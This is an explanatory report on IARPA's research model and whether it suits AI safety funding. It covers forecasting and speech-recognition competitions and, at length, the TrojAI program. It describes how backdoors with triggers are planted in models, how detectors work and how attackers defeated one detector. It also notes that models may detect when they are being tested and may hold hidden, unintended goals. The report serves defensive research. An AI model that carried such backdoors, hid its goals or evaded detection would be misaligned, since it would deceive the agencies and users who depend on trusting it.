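# IARPA as a template for government-funded AI assurance and safety research

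## What IARPA is and the case for copying it

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. It dates from 2007 and is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies. According to IARPA's *Our Mission*, after the attacks of September 2001 the intelligence agencies wanted an organization like the military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), one that could explore new technology well before its uses were worked out.

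IARPA pays companies, universities and consortia to do research and has no laboratories of its own. It also has no operational mission, according to IARPA's *About Us*, and other agencies put the results to use. A briefing by IARPA (2017) names sixteen customers, including the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Treasury and the Coast Guard. In a 2018 interview that IARPA (2024) later released as a podcast, Jason Matheny, director from 2015 to 2018, likened the agency to a crowd-sourced Q Branch, the gadget workshop in the James Bond films. He said it was working with more than 500 outside organizations.

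Most of this research is unclassified, and researchers publish much of it, although the agencies that use it work in secret. Catherine Marsh, director from 2019 to 2024, explained in the same podcast series that IARPA takes an idea as far as a working prototype, which the agencies then develop for uses that are often classified. Before a program starts, staff ask what needs protecting, from whom and why, and identify the point at which the work would have to be classified. They review those answers every six months because the technology changes.

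Governments have begun to fund AI safety research, and they could copy how IARPA runs its programs. Whether they should depends a good deal on the details of how a program is run.

### From idea to handover

A program starts with one person's idea. The program manager designs the program, sets its tests and milestones, and runs its budget. Managers serve a limited term of three to five years, which IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM* gives as the typical length of a program. To get approval, the manager must answer a set of questions that George Heilmeier, a former DARPA director, expected every proposal to answer. IARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* list them: what are you trying to do, how do people do it now and where does that fall short, what is new in your approach, what difference would success make, what will it take in time and money, and what are the program's "mid-term and final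 exams"? The manager therefore has to say how the research could fail before it begins. If an idea is too raw for that, IARPA can first fund a "seedling", a study of about a year.

The manager also has to find people who will want the result. Rob Rahmer, who directed IARPA's Office of Analysis, said on IARPA's podcast *Disbelief to Doubt* that these "transition partners" are researchers and operational staff from the intelligence agencies. They help set the targets and may supply a baseline from their current tools. Each agency has a research office for its own needs, so IARPA needs interest from more than one and looks for problems that several share.

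IARPA then issues a public call for proposals. Shortly before the call, it usually holds a Proposers' Day, where the manager presents the plan to possible bidders. The bidders can meet one another there, and their questions can still change the text of the call, as IARPA's *Proposers' Days* explains. The call states a problem and leaves the method open. In Marsh's example, IARPA asks for a battery with 50% more energy density, and the bidders propose how to achieve it.

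IARPA then funds several research teams, which it calls performers, and makes sure they are trying different approaches. A program typically costs tens of millions of dollars over several years. It runs in phases with numerical targets, and every six months, or sometimes every year, a separate test and evaluation team measures each performer's progress. An approach that misses its targets loses its funding. The testers, whose own funding does not depend on the results, come from national laboratories, other government laboratories, federally funded research centers and university-affiliated centers. A program often has two or three such groups. Marsh put their share at 25% of IARPA's budget, the same figure Matheny had given seven years earlier in Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017).

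Sometimes every team in a program fails. In MIST, teams tried to store data in DNA, and after 42 months none had come near the targets. Marsh talked about this openly, and IARPA writes up such failures so that other agencies don't fund the same failed approaches. When several approaches succeed, IARPA has in recent years kept all of them going to the end. The reason is specific to spying, since the agencies will still have other techniques if an adversary discovers one.

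The handover to agencies, or transition, is less strict than the scoring before it. Rahmer said that agencies have taken up many technologies that missed the final targets, because they still beat what the agencies had, perhaps tenfold. But Matheny admitted that he had routinely underestimated how hard it is to move even well-tested methods into large organizations, and some of his best successes came from junior officers who passed a tool around among colleagues. IARPA hired a chief of technology transition, whose team tripled the rate of handovers. By the 2017 briefing, more than 70% of completed research had gone to government partners. Matheny told Government Executive that the rate should be nearer 50%, because a higher one meant that IARPA was picking easy problems.

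IARPA's test teams do not score its decisions about what to fund. Its review panels, like those at most science funders, discuss proposals as a group. Matheny called this pretty much the worst way to reach a good conclusion and wished he had run experiments on the alternatives. The gap is odd because IARPA had run large forecasting tournaments to study this sort of judgment. It also matters to anyone thinking of copying the agency, because the rigorous testing starts only after someone has picked the problem.

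### Assurance and safety

AI assurance and AI safety work could both go through such a cycle. AI assurance means producing evidence that an AI system will behave as required. The evidence must be strong enough to support a decision to use the system. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from goals or behavior their makers did not intend.

Assurance starts with a particular system and a written requirement. For example, an agency about to install software that works out where a video was filmed will want to know how often the software is wrong and whether an adversary could make it wrong on purpose. These questions matter even if nobody thinks the software is dangerous. Safety researchers may have neither a system nor a requirement to start from. They might study why training sometimes gives a model goals that nobody chose, and how anyone would notice.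 Those questions apply to whole classes of systems, including ones that do not exist yet.

The overlap is still large. Evidence that a particular model conceals no harmful behavior would serve both purposes, and TrojAI, IARPA's program on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models, falls within this overlap. A buyer wants to know whether someone has tampered with the model. The same methods would matter a great deal for safety if they could also find harmful behavior that no one planted, but it is very uncertain whether they can.

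IARPA approached AI from the assurance side. In a 2018 interview with IARPA, Matheny said that worries about Skynet, the murderous AI of the Terminator films, should probably give way to worries about "digital Flubber", meaning systems that are fairly stupid but misdirected or fragile. He had in mind bad training data and tricks that a high-school student could use to make an image classifier mistake a school bus for an ostrich. This was a fair description of the image classifiers of 2018, but it fits the AI agents of 2026 much less well. Some years later, Rahmer's list of future problems was still mostly about security, in particular how to protect a model when several organizations each train a part of it. IARPA's record, good or bad, is therefore mainly evidence about assurance, and applying it to safety requires a further argument.

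### The argument in five premises

The case for copying IARPA comes down to something like this:

1. Important safety problems can be stated as scored problems: research tasks with a fixed definition, test data and a numerical measure of success.
2. Someone independent of the researchers can do the scoring.
3. A rise in the score means a safer system.
4. An identified customer will use the results.
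5. A program of a few years can keep up with AI.

If all five premises hold, a government should copy IARPA, or at least it would need a good reason not to. It could compare rival approaches on equal terms, learn early which ones don't work, and have users ready to take up the results. If a problem cannot be scored, there is no program to run, and everyone can see that. It seems clearly worse if the score can rise without the system getting safer, because the program then appears to be working and the government ends up more confident than it should be.

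IARPA's own experience bears on each premise, though most of it comes from other fields.

Scoring problems requires data, and getting it was Rahmer's hardest lesson as manager of CAUSE, a program to forecast cyberattacks. He had a plan for getting data and two backups, and all three failed. The last failed when an organization that had planned to share its data decided not to, which he says effectively ended the program. IARPA has since required bidders on some programs to provide data that every team can use. In AI safety, the equivalent would be a set of models known to have dangerous goals and others known not to, and it is not obvious who could provide them.

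That difficulty also affects independent scoring. A tester can grade a translation because somebody speaks the language. To grade a detector of hidden goals, the tester needs the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each test item, and nobody knows how to look that up.

A system can do well on tests and still be unsafe, as Marsh learned while working in industry before IARPA. Her team had built a battery for a Mars lander and put it through vibration tests that imitate a launch. The team thought the tests had gone well, but the battery exploded as an engineer carried it back to the laboratory. Colleagues from other product lines traced the fault to a press that left a sharp edge on the electrodes. Marsh concluded that her team had not asked all the right questions. AI systems can be harder to test than batteries because their purpose may be less clear, they may detect that they are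 being tested, and their failures can go unnoticed.

The requirement for a customer looks easier to meet, at least for assurance. Intelligence agencies buy AI systems and want to trust them, so they have reason to become transition partners. For broader safety research, the company that trains the model would often have to act on the results, but it is not one of IARPA's customers and has no duty to adopt them.

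Industry can also overtake IARPA's programs while they are running. Rahmer said that in the language technology programs, the performers' tools beat the ones in common use early on, but industry then catches up, and at some point IARPA has to accept that a component is obsolete and move on. A four-year program that opened in the summer of 2022 would have set its targets before ChatGPT was released.

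People who doubt one or more of these premises have other ways to spend the money. A government could build an AI safety institute, a permanent body whose own technical staff test advanced models as they appear. It could keep the empowered program manager but drop the fixed exam, on the view that it is too early in the field to know what the exam should be. It could give researchers open-ended grants, because the deepest questions have no known answers to grade results against. Or it could leave the research to the AI companies, which have the models and the computing power, and focus on regulating those companies.

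### What changed in 2025 and 2026

All of this describes IARPA as its former directors knew it. The agency has changed since, and so has the office above it.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced ODNI 2.0, a plan to cut the office's staff by nearly half and its budget by more than $700 million a year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Gabbard Announces Large Cuts to Intelligence Office Staff and Budget*. The staff fell from about 2,000 in January 2025 to about 1,300 by mid-June 2026, and was little more than half its original size by late July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). Gabbard's acting successor, Bill Pulte, finished a fourth round of layoffs on July 26. Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed a ceiling of 650 full-time staff,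 according to MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*. These figures are for ODNI as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the loss fell on IARPA.

Meanwhile IARPA started a new kind of program. On April 29, 2026, IARPA (2026) released five of them under a framework called the Emerging Technology Accelerator. Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, describes what each is for:

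- ARCADE: an AI assistant that helps engineers choose parts and design circuits.
- COSMIC: an AI system that answers intelligence questions from commercial satellite data and open sources.
- DECIPHER: software that detects slang, jargon and coded language and defines it.
- LocUS: software that works out where a video was shot from its sound and pictures.
- MOVES: video analysis that helps assess neurological conditions from a distance.

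All five programs use AI as a tool, and none is about making AI safe or showing that it is. In early May they were the only research programs open for proposals on IARPA's *R&D Opportunities* page.

The contracts are "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary federal procurement rules and are meant to attract firms that would not normally bid for government work. According to Smith, a prototype project qualifies if a nontraditional contractor or nonprofit research institution plays a significant part, if all the significant outside participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors, or if outside sources pay at least a third of the cost. IARPA's 2017 briefing already listed these agreements alongside contracts, grants and prizes.

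The Accelerator keeps a fair amount of the old cycle. Sweetspot's *A--DOI-ETA-FY26-30* (2026), a contract-tracking service's summary of the call, lists open competition, metrics for each program, and independent test and evaluation, with the Interior Department as IARPA's contracting partner. The main change is that programs are shorter. Govly's *Emerging Technology Accelerator (ETA) Program* (2026), a similar summary, gives 12 to 18 months per program, while the older ones ran for three to five years. The purpose has also changed. IARPA's *ETA Proposers Day (ARCADE, COSMIC, DECIPHER, LOCUS, MOVES)* (2025) gives the aim as closing the gap between "emerging solutions" and their use by the agencies.

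The Solutions Marketplace, which IARPA announced in July 2026, moves further from the old model. Vendors pitch their products in short videos and get feedback from agencies that might buy them, according to Washington Technology's *IARPA launches new acquisition marketplace* (2026). Expert assessors review submissions every 30 days, and IARPA lists the ones they accept in a catalogue from which any intelligence agency can fund a purchase. Submissions stay open until the end of July 2027 (Host, *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition*, 2026). Cyber and AI security is one of the topics, so a company with an AI assurance product could reach the CIA on the strength of an expert assessment, which is a much lighter check than a program's repeated testing against rivals.

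Officials are open about the change of direction. Aaron Lukas, the second-ranking official at ODNI, said in the July announcement by IARPA (2026) that the goal was to "push beyond conventional research and development models". Officials also describe IARPA's work differently now. "We don't have requirements here," Marsh said in 2024. "We have challenges." She said she was not going out to buy a water bottle but asking what people could do to hold a liquid in space or in a desert. Two years later Russell Miller, the current director, wanted IARPA to be the "front door for the [intelligence community's] emerging technology requirements". The Marketplace is more or less a place to make the kind of purchase Marsh ruled out.

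So IARPA still follows part of the template. The Accelerator keeps the measured targets and separate testers but runs for between a fifth and a half of the old time, while the Marketplace keeps the customers and drops the research. For AI safety, programs of 12 to 18 months have a better chance of keeping up with the technology, and a government worried about pace might well prefer them. But programs this short need existing work to build on. Assurance may have enough, since companies there already have products to sell. Much less exists for dealing with models that have goals their makers never intended. The older IARPA is probably the better template for that problem, because it would pay several teams for years to work on something that might turn out to be impossible.

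## What makes a research problem suitable for a scored competition

The older IARPA could pay several teams for years to attempt something that might be impossible, because it checked every six months whether any of them was getting closer. Those checks need a scored problem, but having one doesn't guarantee much. Someone could count how often an AI model uses the word "safe", and the count would qualify. A score is likely to move a field forward only if five further conditions hold:

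- Ground truth exists, and only the tester knows it.
- Scoring is cheap and repeatable. Teams can try dozens of ideas, and two testers who grade the same output get the same number.
- The test data can stay sealed. Performers never see the items, and the testers run the performers' software on them. A team that has seen the test can tune its system to it, even without meaning to.
- Partial progress shows. A slightly better method gets a slightly better score, so a manager can tell a slow start from a dead end.
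- The score tracks the real aim. A system that does better on the test also does better at the job.

IFP's *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), a proposal for a federal office that would commission AI challenges, has a similar list. It takes three requirements from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: a vast number of possible solutions to search, a clear objective, and either plentiful data or a reliable simulator. It adds that a challenge should be hard to game. The proposal cites FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, as an example of how quickly a score can drive progress in a field. When FrontierMath launched in 2024, no model solved more than 2% of the problems, and within months the best model solved 25%. IFP budgets $5 million for each new evaluation, so a test can be expensive to build even if it costs little to run.

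### Speech recognition

Speech recognition had a poor reputation by the end of the 1960s. In a letter published in 1969, John Pierce of Bell Labs complained that researchers built a recognizer, demonstrated it and left behind no reliable knowledge that others could use. His complaint was hard to answer while each laboratory tested its own system on its own speakers and vocabulary.

In the 1980s DARPA funded several laboratories' work on speech recognition and gave them a common test. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organized it. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes the first round. Texas Instruments recorded people reading aloud from a set of 2,200 sentences about managing naval resources. About half of the recordings were for training the systems. For systems meant to work with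 any speaker, the Bureau chose 100 test sentences, ten each from seven men and three women. It sent the test material in late February to Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN, which had to report their results at a meeting in March.

Ground truth took almost no work to produce, because the speakers were reading from a script. But the Bureau still had to decide what counted as a word. It counted Hong Kong as one word, Bering Strait as two, and the year 1987 as three. Without such rules, two laboratories with identical output could have reported different scores.

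The Bureau asked for results both by sentence and by word, and partial progress shows much more clearly in the word scores. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and added none. The test sentences averaged a little over eight words. If a system gets each word right half the time and its errors are independent, it will get about 0.4% of eight-word sentences right. Improving to 70% of words, which is a large step, raises that to only about 6%, so a manager who looked at sentence scores alone might well have cancelled the project.

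The word error rate became the standard measure in speech recognition. It is the number of words the system got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "show the ships near Hawaii" and the system prints "show ships near Havana", it has made two errors in five words, an error rate of 40%.

The test data were weakly sealed by IARPA's standards. The laboratories ran the tests themselves and used their own scoring software. The rules forbade them to tune a system by running it repeatedly on the test sentences, but allowed them to re-use the sentences to compare grammars, algorithms and system designs. Pallett recognized that such extensive re-use amounted to training on the test. Some teams had also fitted their grammars to the whole set of sentences, including the test sentences. NIST fixed part of this fairly quickly. It ran four rounds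 of tests between March 1987 and February 1989 and, as Pallett later reported, developed a uniform scoring procedure and software for it.

The recorded test was also very different from real use, so the first round included visitors who read sentences to the systems in person. In half an hour, the systems got through only three to five of the 30 sentences. Even those visitors were reading prepared text into a headset in a quiet room, which is far easier to transcribe than conversation. In later NIST tests, word error rates for telephone conversations were still 25–30%, according to Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. The magazine reported that error rates were about ten times higher for conversation than for simpler problems, and higher still for meetings recorded from a few feet away.

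So DARPA and NIST moved the tests to harder speech. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 5.9% on one of NIST's older sets of telephone conversations, about the same as that of professional transcribers. The recordings may not match those behind the 25–30% figure, but the improvement is large either way. Shared tests were only part of the cause, since computing power and training data also grew enormously, but they let everyone see which methods were working.

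### The forecasting tournament

IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation program (ACE), which ran from 2010 to 2015, looked for better ways to combine many people's judgments about world events. Five teams recruited thousands of people, who answered about 100 questions a year, according to a government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*. Every day the teams sent their probabilities to an independent evaluator, who scored them against what happened. IARPA wanted to beat the benchmark, the simple average of a group's forecasts, by more than 50%.

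The intelligence agencies chose the questions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) mentions oil prices, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. Nobody had to keep the answers secret, because the events being forecast had not happened yet.

How to score forecasts was less obvious, because a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance isn't necessarily wrong if it doesn't happen. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt one can assign a probability to a unique event at all. ACE didn't have to settle that dispute because it scored a large number of forecasts together. It used the Brier score, which *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed for weather forecasts.

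For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose the event happens. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a forecast of 0.6 scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecasts score 0.81 and 0.36. The bolder forecaster therefore gains 0.15 on the cautious one by being right and loses 0.45 by being wrong. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 on everything. (Brier's original version adds a matching term for the event not happening, which doubles all these numbers.)

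Brier was worried about forecasters who "play the system", which he thought was often easier than analyzing the weather. His score removes the temptation. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is *p*, and she reports *f*. Her expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

She can't change the term *p*(1 − *p*), which depends only on how uncertain the rain is. The term (*f* − *p*)² is zero if she reports what she believes and positive otherwise. If she thinks the chance of rain is 70%, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while 0.9 has 0.25 and 1.0 has 0.30. Without the squaring, the score would be the distance between forecast and outcome. The honest forecast would then have an expected score of 0.42 and a forecast of 1.0 only 0.30, so she would do best to exaggerate.

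The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and Mellers, won easily. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best methods beat the control group's average by 60% and the other teams by 40%, and that 86.2% of its daily forecasts were on the right side of 50/50. The case study puts the margin over the benchmark at about 70% after two years. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives 60% for the first year and 78% for the second, and infers that "60% better" means a Brier score 60% lower. If so, a control group score of 0.20 would correspond to a project score of 0.08.

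The project also ran experiments inside the tournament, randomly assigning forecasters to work alone or together, with or without training, to estimate where its lead came from. Better recruits, training, and working in teams or prediction markets each added roughly 10%. The statistical method for combining the forecasts added another 35%. It gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined forecast toward 0% or 100%, so an average of 70% might become 90%.

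Each year the project also put its top 2% of forecasters into teams of "superforecasters". In the second year their combined forecasts beat the goals IARPA had set for the fourth, although some experts had predicted that they had just been lucky and would soon fall back to the average. Without a score, it would have been very hard to tell whether they were skilled or lucky, or to notice a 10% gain from an hour of training.

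The team that wins a competition doesn't necessarily add the most to knowledge, as Tetlock and colleagues point out. One of the losing teams found a way to tell forecasters who contribute from those who free ride, and another argued for a different measure of accuracy. Forecasting took about an hour a week, and the four losing teams struggled to recruit and keep enough people.

Even the Brier score can reward the wrong behavior when the rules around it are careless. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found several examples on public forecasting sites. A forecaster who knows an event's true probability *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is larger for more uncertain events. If her average is 0.09 and she wants to keep it low, she should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%. Prizes for the top few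 places give people a reason to distort their forecasts and keep information to themselves.

Sempere and Lawsen also proved that the scoring on Good Judgment Open, a public site that grew out of the project, can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities well above what they believe. The site averages a forecaster's daily scores over the days a question is open. If the event happens early, the average covers few days, so each day's forecast counts for more when a high forecast was right. A program manager who copies ACE would therefore need to check all the incentives, including who picks the questions and how the prizes work.

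### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The most famous claim about the tournament is that its top forecasters beat professional analysts who had access to classified information. David Ignatius of the Washington Post reported in November 2013 that the margin was about 30%. The main evidence is a study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues, which compared the project with a prediction market where only intelligence analysts could trade on the outcomes of events. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, the project's best methods were 34.7% more accurate than the market over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. But the winning method combined forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary forecasters, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that no data directly compare superforecasters with analysts.

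Part of the gap may come from how the two sides combined their forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that the analysts' market apparently had little trading, which makes a market less accurate, while the project combined its forecasts with a sophisticated formula. When the project's forecasters traded in their own market, they did about as well as the analysts, and the plain average of their forecasts was notably worse. Goldstein's team had also picked the best formula after seeing the results, though several others came within 2% of it.

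It isn't clear that the analysts' market beat ordinary intelligence reports either. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) found that the market's probabilities were closer to the truth by 0.114 on average. But intelligence reports usually express likelihood in words, so five other analysts had to read them and estimate the probability each one implied, just after writing down their own forecasts on the same questions.

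Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is ...*, reanalyzed the data and found that the readers' own views had probably influenced their estimates of what the reports meant. Readers who forecast well also seemed to find accurate forecasts in the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across only five people. The five readers' own forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, close to the market's 0.188, while their estimates of what the reports meant scored 0.252. Mandel concluded that the study had in effect compared the market with five more analysts.

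The agencies could have avoided most of this confusion by scoring their own forecasts, but they did not do so systematically, as Friedman and Zeckhauser complained in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. According to the case study, analysts may be reluctant to give numbers that someone can later check. ACE showed clearly whose method worked best, which was what IARPA had asked, but it provided little evidence about people who had never taken the same test.

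### When the tester has to make the answer

An advantage of ACE was that nobody had to produce the answers. A leader either lost power by the date in the question or didn't, whatever IARPA and the teams believed. In speech recognition, the testers made their own data by having people read sentences aloud, and that test turned out to be much too easy. But researchers could use transcripts of real telephone calls to measure how misleading the easy test was, and then to replace it.

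In much of AI safety, the tester has to create the correct answers used for scoring and may have no real cases to check them against. How much this matters depends on the problem.

One such problem is whether a model resists misuse, for example by refusing to help someone build a weapon. A tester can send it harmful requests and count how often it gives real help. Expert judgments of the replies provide a rough ground truth, though experts are expensive and sometimes disagree. The tester can keep the requests secret, and a fall in that rate from 20% to 5% would be easy to detect. The test would also need harmless requests, or a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The main weakness is that real attackers keep trying new methods until one works, so a model could do well on a fixed list of requests and still be easy to break. Misuse resistance still looks like a good subject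 for a competition, especially if the program also pays some teams to attack the models.

Detecting a planted backdoor fits the conditions even better, at least in principle. A backdoor, or Trojan, is hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The tester trains some models with a backdoor and some without, so it knows which are which. It can make hundreds of these models, keep them on its own computers and run each team's detector there. A detector that is a little better than guessing gets a slightly better score. It is uncertain whether the tester's backdoors resemble the ones a real adversary would plant, and TrojAI's experience is most useful on this question.

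Hidden, unintended goals are much harder to test for, because the tester needs models known to have them and others known not to. The tester could train a goal into a model on purpose, but this could meet every condition except the last, because the detector might be picking up traces of the deliberate training that a goal arising by accident would not leave. Researchers do sometimes catch an ordinary model pursuing something its makers didn't want, which provides a few real positive cases. Negative cases are harder to find, because a failed search for a hidden goal doesn't show that the model has none.

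## TrojAI: IARPA's program to detect hidden backdoors in AI models

In TrojAI the testers knew which models were clean because they had made all the test models. IARPA presented the program to possible bidders in February 2019, issued its call for proposals that May and began work in 2020. In 2022 it extended TrojAI to more kinds of AI model and added a second task, removing a backdoor without ruining the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the program's final report, gives the fullest account. Its authors include the program manager, the testers and the researchers they tested. They had good reason to present TrojAI well, so their discouraging findings are fairly credible.

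Four groups did the research, led by the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, the defense contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. They had partners at universities such as Purdue and Boston University. Four other organizations did the testing: NIST, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

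IARPA had in mind an agency that gets a finished model from a contractor, or downloads one, and cannot see how it was trained. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, describes an attack on a model that reads traffic signs. The attacker adds a few pictures to the training data that show stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labeled as a speed limit sign. The trained model still recognizes ordinary stop signs, so it passes ordinary tests, but anyone can make it misread a stop sign by putting a yellow sticker on it. The trigger, here the yellow square, can also be something that already exists in the world. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians and takes anyone with a military patch for a civilian.

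The research teams had to write software that examines a finished model and estimates the probability that it contains a backdoor. Searching the training data for tampered examples was mostly outside the program, since the software is meant for a buyer who doesn't have that data.

### Building the test models

The testers built 19,264 models for the program's rounds and put backdoors in about half of them. Adding up the rounds that Reese and colleagues list gives these totals:

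| Kind of model | Models | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Older language models | 6,882 | judging whether a product review is positive |
| Image classifiers | 6,790 | recognizing a traffic sign |
| Cybersecurity models | 2,568 | spotting malware in a PDF file |
| Reinforcement learning agents | 1,912 | crossing a grid without stepping in lava |
| Object detectors | 918 | drawing a box around each animal in a photograph |
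| Large language models | 194 | following a user's instructions |

Large language models make up 1% of the models but a quarter of the data by size. The program had the fewest test cases for the kind of AI that now matters most because these models are expensive to train and store.

Making a good backdoored model took care. If the testers had put a red polygon only on stop signs and changed those signs' labels, the model might have learned to react to a red polygon on any sign. So they often put the same polygon on other signs, with the correct labels, to teach the model that the polygon mattered only on a stop sign. In other models, the trigger worked only in one part of the picture or in one color. Some triggers were Instagram-style filters that changed the color of the whole image, which caused trouble for detectors that looked for a small patch.

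The clean models needed as much attention, because a badly trained model that keeps mistaking one sign for another looks a lot like a model with a backdoor. The testers therefore tried to make every model accurate and hard to fool, and they kept a backdoored model only if its trigger worked reliably. This left 28,235 models unused. Some were extras, and others had failed the standards for accuracy or trigger reliability, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, which offers the unused models to the public.

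### Sealed testing

For most rounds the testers divided the models into three sets. They published the training set, with labels, so that the teams could develop their detectors. They kept the test set and the holdout set to themselves. A submission then went through these steps:

1. The team packed its detector, with all the software it needed, into a single file and uploaded it.
2. NIST's system copied the file to an isolated virtual machine and cut off its access to the network.
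3. The detector examined the sealed models and gave each one a probability between 0 and 1.
4. NIST compared these with the ground truth, posted the score on a public leaderboard and sent the team its logs.

In DARPA's first speech tests, the laboratories ran the tests themselves. NIST considered doing the same for TrojAI but decided against it, because researchers who had the models could have studied them one by one, and the buyer needs a tool that works automatically. This decision required a good deal of engineering, because researchers often write code that they expect to supervise, and this code had to run unattended on someone else's machine. NIST set up a separate server just so that teams could find out why their software had crashed.

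The holdout set was used to detect overfitting to the test set. A team could submit about every 12 hours, so it could try many small changes, keep those that raised its score and gradually fit its detector to the test set without ever seeing it. Such a detector would do worse on the holdout set. The testers checked several teams' submissions to the image round of February 2021 and found no sign of overfitting.

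Some detectors overfit to the public training models. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on those models and badly on both sealed sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the sealed sets, where it beat the round's target. Without sealed data, the team could easily have mistaken the earlier detectors for its best.

### The two scores

NIST at first ranked detectors by their average cross-entropy over all models. The score for each model was minus the natural logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct answer, so lower was better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69, and a team had to halve that to beat one of the early rounds. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A detector that gives a clean model a 0.9 chance of having a backdoor scores 2.3 on that model, and one that gives it 0.999 scores 6.9.

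The program later switched to ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Suppose a detector assigns backdoor probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98 to two backdoored models and 0.95 and 0.90 to two clean ones. Both backdoored models rank above both clean ones, so the ROC-AUC is 1.0. But the probabilities for the clean models are far too high, and the detector's cross-entropy is 1.33, nearly twice as bad as assigning 0.5 to every model. If the detector had given the first clean model 0.985 instead of 0.95, one of the four backdoored-clean pairs would be in the wrong order and the ROC-AUC would fall to 0.75.

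NIST changed the main score because teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. In the September 2022 image round, one team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26, while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. In a round on PDF malware, the detector with the lowest cross-entropy output only two probabilities, 0 and 0.92. Another detector from the same team separated clean from backdoored models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992 against 0.958, but had a worse cross-entropy.

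This was legitimate, because cross-entropy, like the Brier score, rewards well-calibrated probabilities, which a buyer would want. ROC-AUC measures only the ranking, so the buyer must decide what score should trigger an alarm. That decision is hard because half the test models had backdoors, and presumably far fewer models in real use do. On TrojAI's test sets, a detector that flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones would be correct in nine out of ten alarms. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

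### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

The teams started with many ideas and ended up with two main ways to detect a backdoor.

Weight analysis looks for traces of tampering in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A team summarizes the weights of each labeled training model, for example by their averages and extremes in each layer, and trains a simple classifier to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones. One version skips the summaries, subtracts the weights of the public model that the attacker probably started from, and runs a logistic regression on the differences that best separate the two groups. The trained classifier can check a new model quickly, without running it or needing any data for it.

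The logistic regression worked well in some rounds and failed in others that look very similar. It scored a ROC-AUC of 0.96 on the object detectors of August 2022 and 0.52, about the same as guessing, on those of February 2023. The method is easier to use when all the models started from the same public model. When the testers trained models from scratch, each one ended up with very different weights, and even equivalent neurons could be in a different order. Sorting the weights by size helps with the order, and it raised the score from 0.54 to 0.87 on one outside set of digit-reading models.

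The method also requires many labeled models similar to the suspect one, and it does worse on large models, where the traces of a backdoor are faint. An attacker who knows the method can try to hide these traces. The method gives the buyer a probability without supporting evidence, which is a problem if the buyer then wants to accuse a supplier.

Later work has removed some of these limits. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that needs no labeled models and identifies part of the trigger. It found a correct piece of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. But attackers who knew how the method worked cut that to 0 of 16, and in one version of the attack the backdoor still worked every time. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) points out that the clean models in earlier tests apparently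 never had a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. A company might train a model to add a warning whenever a user mentions a certain drug, and it is unclear whether a detector could tell that rule from an attack.

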